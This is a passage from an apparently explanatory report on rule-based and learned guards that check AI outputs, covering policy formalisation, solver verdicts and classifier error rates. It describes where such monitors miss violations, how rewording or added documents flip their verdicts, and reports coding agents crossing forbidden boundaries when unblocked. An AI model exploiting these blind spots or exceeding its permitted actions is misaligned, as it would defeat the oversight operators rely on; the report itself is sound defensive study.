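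An example shows why this works. If a sample of 10,000 outputs has 150 cells with exactly one output each, an output picked at random from the sample has a 1.5% chance of being the only one in its cell. Such an output would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. We therefore estimate that about 1.5% of the next outputs will fall into unseen cells.

This can differ from the uncovered rate, because the rules may already cover some of the unseen cells. The two are equal if a team writes a rule for every cell it has seen and for no others. The method isn't much use for the refund guard, since almost any sample of 10,000 requests would include all 18 cells. It is more useful for a guard like Nguyen and colleagues', which has eight fields with sub-fields and allows a very large number of combinations.

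#### When the model or the users change

Both calculations assume that future outputs will resemble the sample, which may not hold for a new version of the model. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five rule-based checks on clinical advice from language models. When they gave one small model extra training on safety examples, the share of its unchecked outputs that broke a rule rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, depending on the test. The model's clinical reasoning was intact, but it often failed to produce the format that the checks required. Training it on another 400 examples that demonstrated the format solved the problem.

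Replacing the model can matter even more. Wu and colleagues ran the same checks on five models and let them correct their own outputs, with no clinician to take over those that still failed. The share of final outputs that broke a rule ranged from 0% to 50% across the models, so an estimate from one could have been far off for another.

The mix of users also changes. In January, a shop may receive many return requests from people who got the item as a present and don't know the purchase date. A sample from October would contain hardly any such requests.

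Beno's results suggest that a model can miss more rule matches in new situations. With detailed rule descriptions, a model called Jev missed 1.8% of the rule matches in the main test. On 16 new scenarios that Beno added later, it missed 4.4%. The second test was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Operators should also estimate the rate from a new sample of outputs, not the ones they used to write the rules. A team that finds 40 uncovered cases in a log and writes rules for all of them will find none when it checks the same log again. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own system, which evaluates new rules partly on the examples that prompted them.

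### What researchers have measured

There is no general figure for how often rule guards around language models meet cases their rules don't cover. The closest published figures come from tests of particular guards. The rules that Nguyen and colleagues' system learned left 11% to 20% of new test events uncovered. About half of those events were unsafe, which is surely a far higher share than most companies see. In medicine, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, found only six studies on guards and other supporting systems for monitoring drug safety.

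#### How many requirements rules can enforce

The best evidence on written policies comes from Hong and colleagues, who found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements they examined. They also tested how often an agent broke the enforceable requirements when these appeared only in its instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-5 on ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Requirements that fixed rules could enforce | Runs that broke one without a guard | Tasks completed without a guard | Tasks completed with a guard |
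|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guards blocked all these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something else. But for the airline, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

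The medical guard enforced 23 of the 34 requirements. Of the other 11, the tool already enforced one, and ten needed expert knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right units for each medicine. Those ten have no working rule until someone, such as a hospital, supplies that knowledge.

The 74% is a share of requirements, and some requirements apply to far more outputs than others. A ban on cancelling a flight that has already departed matters only when a customer asks for such a cancellation. The requirement to give no information that didn't come from the user or a tool applies to almost every message, and fixed rules can't enforce it. The share of messages that the rules can't fully judge could therefore be much higher than a quarter, while the share of tool calls could be much lower.

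The 74% also applies to policies that were already fairly precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests of agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", and didn't explain what the word meant. Only seven of the 80 contained requirements specific enough to check. If company policies are often this vague, people would have to make them more specific before writing rules for them.

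#### Rule checks on medical text

Hakim and colleagues designed their drug-name rule solely to catch names that the model had invented, and it caught every one in a random sample of 20 translations. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. By the rule of three, even if the rule had caught 20 invented names out of 20, its true miss rate could still be about 15%.

Most errors were of other kinds. Experts reviewed 210 translations from the same model, which was small and is now well out of date. They found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 60%, wrong dates or times in 64%, and a wrong or missing side effect or outcome in 71%. The drug-name rule can't detect a wrong date or a mistake about what happened when a patient stopped taking a drug and then started again. Hakim and colleagues list the second of these among the errors that should never occur. Experts found errors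 about stopping or restarting a drug in 6% of the translations.

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest example of how an output can pass the rules without being safe. They tested a larger model on 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospital sites. When the guard could hold back unsafe outputs and refer the user to a clinician, none of the outputs that reached users broke a rule. An emergency doctor then reviewed 50 of the cases without knowing the guard's verdicts. Of the 30 outputs that the guard had allowed, the doctor rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the most serious level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. These outputs passed because the checks weren't designed to catch such errors.

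Five in 30 is 17%, but the sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Only one doctor made the judgements, and another might have disagreed. Still, the gap between 0% and 17% is large enough to show that an operator can't use the rate of rule violations to measure harm.

#### Coding agents

Beno's main test measured how often a guard misses a rule that does apply. It checked which of 23 rules the parser model recognised in synthetic tool calls written by GPT-6. With one-sentence rule descriptions, seven leading models missed every applicable rule in 2.6% to 7.3% of hazardous actions. When each description also included examples and counterexamples, the range fell to 0.5% to 1.3%.

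Strictly speaking, these are parser errors rather than gaps, because a rule did cover the action. In practice the result is the same, since no rule takes effect and the default decides. The better descriptions also cut the share of harmless actions that Jev flagged from 31% to 5%. Beno works for the company that sells the guard, so it helps that the data and rules are public.

For the forgotten tools, there are only individual reports, such as those by Eisele and jankovd. These reports show that the problem occurs in ordinary work, but nobody seems to have counted how many permission files have it.

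There is also a little evidence on how often coding agents attempt actions that a rule would forbid. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents worked on programming tasks with their permission prompts switched off. When nothing blocked them, the agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs with a neutral instructions file. They crossed none in 30 runs that involved software packages and had either a file of rules or no file. Zero crossings in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so this result doesn't prove that the agents behave well.

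## Turning a written policy into rules that a solver can check

The checks described so far start from rules that somebody has already written. Most organisations instead have a handbook or a page of terms and conditions in ordinary language, and rewriting it by hand as rules that a machine can execute and check takes a long time. Some companies and research groups now give this job, called *formalisation*, to a language model. A solver then searches the rules for faults, people review them, and software tests AI outputs against the reviewed rules.

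### How Amazon's service works

AWS sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer uploads a document, and the service returns a list of fields and a set of if-then rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it produces them:

1. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each statement into fields and rules.
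2. If a rule is malformed, the program sends it back to the model with the error message.
3. The program merges fields from different passages that seem to mean the same thing.
4. A checker looks for unused fields, contradictory rules and groups of rules with no connection to the rest.
5. People read the rules, correct them and run tests.

Every field has a description in plain English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in getting translations right. If a field stores months of service but its description is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24.

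When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and the answer into logic, using the policy's fields. A solver compares the translations, and by default the check continues only if all three agree. The solver then tests the answer against the rules. The policy is translated once and each answer is translated when it is checked, and a mistake in either translation can produce a wrong verdict.

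The service checks text, not tool calls, and takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to handle them.

### What the verdicts mean

Suppose the shop loads R1, R2 and R4 into the service, and its assistant tells every customer, "Yes, you can have a refund." The verdict depends on what the customer asked about.

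| The customer's purchase | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $60 ordinary item, two weeks old | Valid | R1 proves the answer |
| $60 ordinary item, six weeks old | Invalid | R4 contradicts it |
| $200 ordinary jacket, two weeks old | Satisfiable | the rules neither prove nor contradict it |
| $60 final-sale scarf, two weeks old | Impossible | R1 and R2 contradict each other |

The gap produces "Satisfiable", which also appears when the customer leaves out a fact, such as the date of purchase. The conflict produces "Impossible", which also appears when the customer's own statements contradict each other. If the three translations disagree, the verdict is "Translation ambiguous", and if the text has nothing to do with the policy's fields, it is "No translations".

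None of these rules takes precedence over another. In Cedar, R2 could work as an exception to R1 because a refusal overrides a permission, but here the author has to write the exception into R1. An and colleagues found that the translating model often failed to do this when a policy stated a rule in one section and its exceptions in another. One airline's policy begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't take a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The model turned these into two separate rules. When a passenger had been denied boarding, the service returned "Impossible" and identified both rules, so a person could correct them.

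A solver can also find possibilities that a reader misses. An and colleagues invented a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. Two Claude models approved the answer because the visit costs $35.75 without credits. Using credits lowers the cost to about $35.34, and the service returned "Satisfiable" with an example in which the visitor gets in.

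A "Valid" verdict covers only the parts of the text that the service could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no field for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "Valid" for this claim. It will probably list the fake note among the text it couldn't translate, but the customer's software has to check that list.

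### How accurate the verdicts are

An and colleagues report that the service "exceeds 99% soundness". They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals:

soundness = 1 − (wrongful approvals ÷ all decisions)

The test checked 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules. The service wrongly approved answers 10 times, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

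By this measure, a checker that approves nothing scores 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report how many correct answers each method approved. The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers directly. The last column is calculated from the reported counts.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrongful approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
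|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 169 (15%) | 10 | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 (28%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three judging models, all agree | 366 (32%) | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judging model with extended thinking | 622 (55%) | 49 | 7.3% |

The service made the fewest wrongful approvals mainly because it approved the fewest answers. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 for the single model with extended thinking, and a difference this small could be chance. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by pointing out that a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee. But the service failed to approve 85% of the correct answers, so the company would need enough employees to handle the ones passed on.

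The wrong answers in the test were also artificial. An and colleagues made most of them by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions, and they note that real mistakes by language models may look different.

On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision using the service's feedback raised the share of chatbot answers it classified as valid from 9% to 46%. Because the same service provided the feedback and checked the final answers, this doesn't show how many of the revised answers were correct.

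### Three places for error

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, divide the work into finding the source text, formalising it and executing the rules. If a shop's extended Christmas returns period is in a memo that nobody uploaded, the rules will be wrong however well the model translates the main policy. They will also be wrong if the model has every document but misreads one. A deterministic engine guarantees only the execution, so it will apply any mistakes in the rules exactly as written.

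Checks for gaps and conflicts catch some mistakes in formalisation, as with the airline's two rules, but a wrong translation can also be perfectly consistent. Suppose the shop's policy contains this sentence:

"We do not refund final-sale items unless they are faulty, unless the label described the fault."

The second "unless" is an exception to the first. The shop will refund a final-sale coat if the zip turns out to be broken, but not if the coat was half price and the label said "broken zip". A faithful translation has two rules:

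- Final-sale, faulty, and the fault not on the label: allow.
- Final-sale, and either not faulty or with the fault on the label: refuse.

A language model might instead read both "unless" clauses as exceptions to the ban:

- Final-sale, and either faulty or with the fault on the label: allow.
- Final-sale, not faulty, and no fault on the label: refuse.

Assuming that labels never describe a fault that doesn't exist, there are three cells for final-sale items.

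| Faulty | Fault on the label | Faithful version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | refuse | **allow** |

In both versions, exactly one rule applies to each cell, so the solver will find no conflicts or gaps in either. Both rules also have an effect. But with the wrong version, a customer could buy the half-price coat, wear it for two weeks and get a refund.

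A solver given both versions could immediately find a case in which they give different decisions, but a team that had the faithful version wouldn't need the other one.

### Programs that write guards for agents

Researchers have built similar pipelines for tool calls. *VeriGuard*, from Google, goes furthest in proving things about the guard. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model read a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" and write two things: a short program that allows or denies actions, and a list of formal constraints on that program. The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It runs tests that a model has written, and finally a verification tool tries to prove

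{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the program p runs, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

The proof shows that the program meets the constraints, but a language model writes the constraints too. If a model misreads the sentence about final-sale goods in the same way both times, it will write a program that refunds the half-price coat and a constraint that requires the refund, and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users checking that the constraints express what they want. A language model also fills in the program's inputs while the agent runs, so the guard also has the usual parser problem.

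*VeriGuard* nevertheless did well in tests. In one test, it had to decide whether hospital staff in various roles were allowed to see particular information from intensive-care databases. It decided every case correctly with each of three language models, while an earlier set of hand-coded rules had scored 81%. In another test, which covered what different users were allowed to do on websites, it caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistakes. Both tests used fairly explicit access rules, which were probably easier to formalise than an airline's refund policy would be.

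*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), from the company Corners, uses much simpler checks, without a solver. A language model extracted rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service tests from earlier sections, and a program then compared each rule with the list of tools. The program had to repair or reject 29 of the 79 airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail rules because they couldn't work.

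The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. Another faulty rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 rules still tested a value that the tool didn't have.

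Among the airline agent's calls that changed something, the finished guard cut the share that broke the policy from 66% to 2.6%. In retail, the share fell from 31% to 6.9%. These figures count only violations of the clauses that Yu and colleagues had encoded for scoring, so they don't measure compliance with the rest of the policy.

*NOMOS* also reports an error that such checks cannot detect. In another set of tests, one rule was weaker than the clause it came from and let through a calendar entry. The rule worked as written, so it had no structural fault to find.

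Language models can also write Cedar rules. The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses fixed checks to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. It uses a second language model to judge whether the rules match the original meaning, because the fixed checks can't compare rules with English.

### The case for running rules outside the model

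In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson and two colleagues argue against giving the policy to a language model and letting it decide each case, which a company might prefer given how error-prone formalisation is. All three are at Aethis, which develops the rule engine they recommend and is testing it on British immigration cases, with solicitors making the decisions. They have published their scenarios and test programs so that others can check the results.

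Simpson and colleagues' main test has 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concern two requirements for British citizenship, 68 an invented law about spacecraft crews, and 58 invented insurance terms for construction projects. They gave eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic the relevant text and the facts of each case, although not every model was run on every test. The leading models they tested made no mistakes on citizenship, where the exceptions are simple.

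The spacecraft law has a chain of exceptions. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in any case. A person therefore meets the requirement if

(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or hours ≥ 1,000

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong. For example, it always rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently because it tied the exemption for veterans to age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven scenarios ten times and never got a correct answer, so a majority vote would not have helped.

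Telling the model to consider each exemption separately was meant to improve its results, but accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Wrongful rejections fell from 7 to 4, while 20 wrongful approvals appeared. This result comes from only one set of instructions, which caused just one mistake with GPT-5.4.

They repeated some of the tests in April and added 16 insurance scenarios.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
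|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68 of 68 | – | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | – | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | – | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | – | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The other two models took shorter versions. GPT-5-nano got 22 of 48 spacecraft scenarios right, and GPT-5.3 got 7 of 11 insurance scenarios.

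By April, the strongest models no longer made most of their earlier mistakes. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at a low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it didn't reason at length. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so these results are weak evidence that today's models can't follow chains of exceptions.

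Simpson and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave different answers in April under the same names and instructions, though neither company had announced a change. A firm that tested a model in March would not have known how it behaved in April. This is a serious concern, but changes in the models may not explain every difference. Simpson and colleagues withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did badly with little reasoning, because they couldn't reproduce it and suspected a fault in their test program. They had already corrected one such fault, which had lowered GPT-5.3's score from 64% to 27%.

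The Aethis engine got all 225 scenarios right, but the expected answers came from the same rules it was running. The score confirms that the engine executes rules correctly. It doesn't show that a language model can write the rules, because people wrote them for this test.

#### A test on other people's tasks

LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, provides a fairer comparison. Simpson and colleagues used nine of its tasks, with 949 cases. A language model drafted the rules from each task's description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case, and the engine applied the rules. This method got 94.8% of the cases right. Sonnet 4.6 alone got 91.8%, and Opus 4.7 got 92.6%.

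Most of the engine's clear advantage came from three tasks that Simpson and colleagues chose because the rules had several parts. On one, about a clause in loan agreements, the engine got 27 of 27 right and Sonnet got 16. On six tasks picked at random, mostly about classifying a single clause or post, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 scored far lower, at 62.7%, largely because of the prompt. On one task, it answered "yes" to almost everything when the prompt included worked examples, and removing them raised its score from 54% to 93%.

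These results suggest that separating the facts from the rules helps when a rule has several parts, at least with the models of early 2026. The stronger argument for an engine is that its rules stay the same until somebody changes them, so a company can test them once and rerun the tests after every edit. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can also keep it unchanged, but it can't read the model's rules.

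### How many translation errors people and tests find

Defenders of formalisation accept that models mistranslate policies, but argue that testing and review catch many of the errors before they affect customers. A test for the half-price coat would expose the wrong version of the final-sale rules, and someone at the shop might well think to run it.

The most direct evidence comes from An and colleagues, who compared rules generated automatically from Ryanair's refund policy with a version that people had spent several hours correcting. They used 62 test cases, 18 of which the service should not have approved. The corrections reduced wrongful approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. The improvement is clear, but with only 18 cases that should have been refused, the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be about 15%. The people correcting the rules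 had also seen some of the tests, and only about a third were new.

Simpson and colleagues treat tests by subject experts as the main safeguard. Experts write cases with expected answers, and the rules must pass all of them before use. AWS lets customers save their tests and rerun them after each change. It can also generate test cases from the rules, which helps catch errors nobody thought to test for. For the wrong final-sale rules, it could generate a case in which the shop refunds a coat whose fault was stated on the label, and an employee would only have to notice that the shop doesn't allow this.

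Tests are less reassuring when there are many fields. The construction insurance rules have 14 fields, which allow more than 150,000 combinations even if project value is divided into only three bands. Many of these combinations are impossible or don't matter, but the 74 tested scenarios are still a small sample. Simpson and colleagues admit that a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and that nobody has independently reviewed their generated rules against authoritative readings of the law.

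Old conversations can supply more cases. Yu and colleagues applied their generated rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without a guard. In one domain, a rule that had passed every structural check refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in conversations where the agent had done its job properly. The method is good at catching rules that refuse too much, but it can miss milder cases because the warning appears only at a 90% refusal rate. One rule refused five of six such calls without triggering it.

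People who review rules without such help may overlook a lot. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that summarises which requests a cloud access policy allows, and asked people to review changes to policies. On the hardest part, reviewers' accuracy was 39% without the tool and 93% with it.

#### Checking the translation automatically

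A program can also translate the rules back into English, translate that English into rules again, and use a solver to check whether the two sets of rules are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. By a separate automatic measure, rules that failed this check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed.

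Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a translation can pass the check and still be wrong. For example, the wrong final-sale rules would translate back as "we refund final-sale items if they are faulty or if the label described a fault". That sentence is clear, so a model would probably turn it into the same wrong rules again, but an employee who read it would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

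In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well various methods detect translations that run properly and return the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning. Their main test used 950 translations by language models, and 260 were of this kind. They scored each method by how often it would rank a correct translation above a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does looking only at the solver's verdict, because the verdict is the same for both. A vote among five translations scored 0.86, and a language model they trained for the task scored 0.96. In a smaller test, translating back and forth scored 0.58.

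A score of 0.96 is good enough to help people decide which rules to read first. But it is a learned judgement, so relying on it puts a learned component back into a process that was supposed to provide a guarantee. The test also counted a translation as correct only if it was equivalent to one reference translation, and most of a company's policies have no such reference.

### Ambiguity and missing fields

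Sometimes a policy has more than one reasonable meaning. Under Ryanair's policy, a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this applies to passengers who still took the delayed flight. Even if three models translate the clause the same way with high confidence, only the airline can decide which meaning should apply.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) aims to certify translations by deriving the possible readings of a sentence and proving that the translation matches at least one. Even if all those readings are reasonable, the certificate doesn't show that the translation matches the reading the company intended. Formalisation can still help, because the questions generated by a pipeline such as *VeriGuard* may alert someone to an ambiguity before a customer does.

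A solver won't report a missing field either, as with the currency of the shop's refunds. Suppose a customer buys the coat labelled "broken zip", and a sleeve comes off the first time they wear it. The faithful rules have one field for whether the coat is faulty and one for whether the label described the fault, but this coat has two faults and the label mentioned only the zip. If the parser records "faulty" and "fault on the label", the guard will refuse the refund.

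## Guards that learn from examples

Instead of writing a rule for the $200 jacket, the shop could have a language model decide. Given the request and the shop's policy, the model would output "allow" or "refuse". It would also output one of these for a gift card or a promise to collect a wardrobe. A learned guard has no gaps in the sense used so far, because it returns a decision in every case. But some of its decisions are wrong, and its operator can't list those in advance.

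### How a learned guard decides

Developers train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until unsafe examples mostly get high scores and safe ones low scores. In use, the guard compares the score p(e) of each event e with a threshold t:

refuse if p(e) ≥ t, otherwise allow

A learned guard scores every event, so it decides every event. An auditor can read a rule guard's rules to work out which events they leave uncovered. The equivalent gaps in a learned guard are the events it decides wrongly, and an auditor can't identify these by reading its billions of internal numbers. Tests can estimate how many there are but can't list them all. Operators can send events that score near the threshold to a person, but this misses the cases in which the guard is confident and wrong.

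Early classifiers of this kind include Meta's Llama Guard (2023), Google's ShieldGemma (2024) and the Allen Institute's WildGuard (2024). They look for general harms such as violence or hate speech. Many newer guards are language models that take the policy as input along with each event, so a company can change the policy by editing text.

A guard trained on general harms can have a weakness much like a gap in hand-written rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from more than 150 official policies in eight areas, including finance, law and education. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the financial violations and 0.3% of the legal ones. It still returned a verdict each time, so the missed violations would have appeared in its logs as thousands of normal approvals.

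Specialist vocabulary causes similar trouble. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding it can mislead investors. A guard that has learned only the ordinary meaning of the word would not flag the request.

### Missed violations and wrongful refusals

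Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards. On social media content, the guards missed 52% of violations on average, and about 30% of what they flagged was harmless. One of the better guards, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, missed 14% of violations in finance, 26% in law and 45% in code generation. Kang and colleagues conclude that guards tend to let violations through to avoid refusing harmless text.

That tendency doesn't hold in every test. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models refused safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small ShieldGemma model blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. But a larger ShieldGemma model missed 94% of the harmful answers in Choi and colleagues' test. A company therefore can't assume a guard's published error rates will apply to its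 own assistant.

Choi and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, using examples that specialists labelled. They trained their own guard, ExpGuard, on data made in much the same way as the test data, which probably gave it an advantage. The table shows results for answers, not users' questions.

| Guard | Harmful answers missed: finance | Medicine | Law | Harmless answers refused: finance | Medicine | Law |
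|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 4% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 30% | 54% | 28% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20% | 23% | 29% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 99% | 89% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of ExpGuard's large apparent lead over WildGuard in catching harmful answers comes from refusing more answers overall. When Choi and colleagues set the thresholds so that each guard refused 1% of harmless answers, both caught 64% of the harmful ones. At 5%, ExpGuard caught 87% and WildGuard caught 82%.

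When violations are rare, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose a bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 50 break a rule. A guard with ExpGuard's error rates for finance would catch about 48 of the 50 but also refuse about 338 harmless answers, so about seven out of eight refusals would be mistakes.

#### What F1 hides

Many studies combine the two kinds of error in one number, F1. *Precision* is the share of flagged events that are real violations, and *recall* is the share of violations that the guard flags. F1 combines them:

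F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard that catches 80 of 100 violations and flags 20 harmless events has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8.

A guard's score depends heavily on how many violations the test contains. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on data derived from 3,120 Chinese financial regulations and tested it on 1,020 questions and their answers. The guard scored 0.90 on the questions, and the best general model scored 0.79. But 73% of the questions were violations, so a guard that refused everything would have scored 0.84. The answers are a better test, because refusing all of them would have scored only 0.47. FinGuard scored 0.85 on them, GPT-5.1 scored 0.64 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.29.

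Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources, without new human labels. Its F1 on 100 expert-written questions rose from 0.68 to 0.94. All 100 were violations, so precision was automatically perfect, and the scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 before the adaptation and 88 after it. The improvement is large, but the test included no harmless questions, so it could not show how often the guard wrongly refuses them.

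#### Models that read the policy

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54% of cases. That fell to 35% when added exceptions and conditional rules brought the total to about 29, and to 13% when the policy used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text.

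This is a harsh test because a conversation typically broke about six rules, and a guard needs to find only one to refuse correctly. Newer models may also do better. But the mistakes are relevant to company policies. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed them. When a rule had exceptions, models often reacted to one phrase that seemed to fit an exception and ignored other facts that ruled it out.

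Asking about one rule at a time raised GPT-5.5's exact matches on the policies with exceptions from 35% to 52%, and those of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model that reads policies, from 2% to 42%. But the guard has to make many calls instead of one, and somebody must first link each exception to the rule it affects, which is part of formalisation.

For tool calls, Sankar and colleagues compared their rule guard with a learned guard called ToolSafe on simulated customer-service tasks. A call that broke a rule took effect in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and none with the rule guard. The small improvement from ToolSafe could be chance. Sankar and colleagues counted violations with the rule guard's own rules, which makes its zero less impressive. With the rule guard, even when the agent received an explanation of each blocked call, its success rate fell from 74% to 66%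 in retail tasks, though it rose slightly in airline and telecom tasks.

### Verdicts that change

Unlike a rule guard, a language model may give different verdicts on identical input, even when its *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs but not on the other ten. It was judging quality, not safety, but a guard that works the same way could refuse one refund and allow an identical one an hour later.

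The wording of a policy can also change a guard's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy in ways that three people confirmed did not change its meaning. The new wording reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rate at which the models contradicted themselves on identical text. Moving the exceptions to their own section at the front had the largest effect on three of the four models. Tidying a policy document could therefore change what customers get, much as reordering a first-match list could.

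These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Weng and colleagues deliberately chose many ambiguous cases, and the four models were small and inexpensive. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra reversals when they reworded the policy.

The text around an event can also change the verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrases of the same text often received different labels, although extra training greatly reduced this. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding one harmless, irrelevant document made five guards noticeably less reliable. Verdicts from hosted models can also change over time. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the share of rule matches that two of the models caught changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

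A newer version of a guard can do worse than the old one on some kinds of content, even if it does better on average. In Kang and colleagues' test, average F1 on Instagram's policies rose from 0.29 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth. But on hate speech, the score fell from 0.78 for the third version to 0.73 for the fourth. The operator has no list of changed rules that would reveal such a loss, so it has to rerun its tests.

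### What a learned guard costs

The fees can be small. In Beno's tests, the model Jev typically took 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, while OpenAI's Decisions API took 190 milliseconds and cost $1.40. At those prices, checking 200,000 outputs a day would cost about $92 with Jev or $280 with the Decisions API. A three-condition rule takes a fraction of a millisecond, but few users would notice the difference. Some providers charge separately for each rule, so costs can rise quickly as the policy grows.

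Wrongful refusals can cost much more than the model's fee. Even at its best false-alarm rate of about 5%, Jev would flag about 50 of every thousand harmless actions. If an employee spends $5 of time on each, the total is $250, over 500 times that fee.

### Errors shared with the model being guarded

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. The share of outputs that are wrong and still get through is

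P(model errs) × P(guard misses, given that the model erred)

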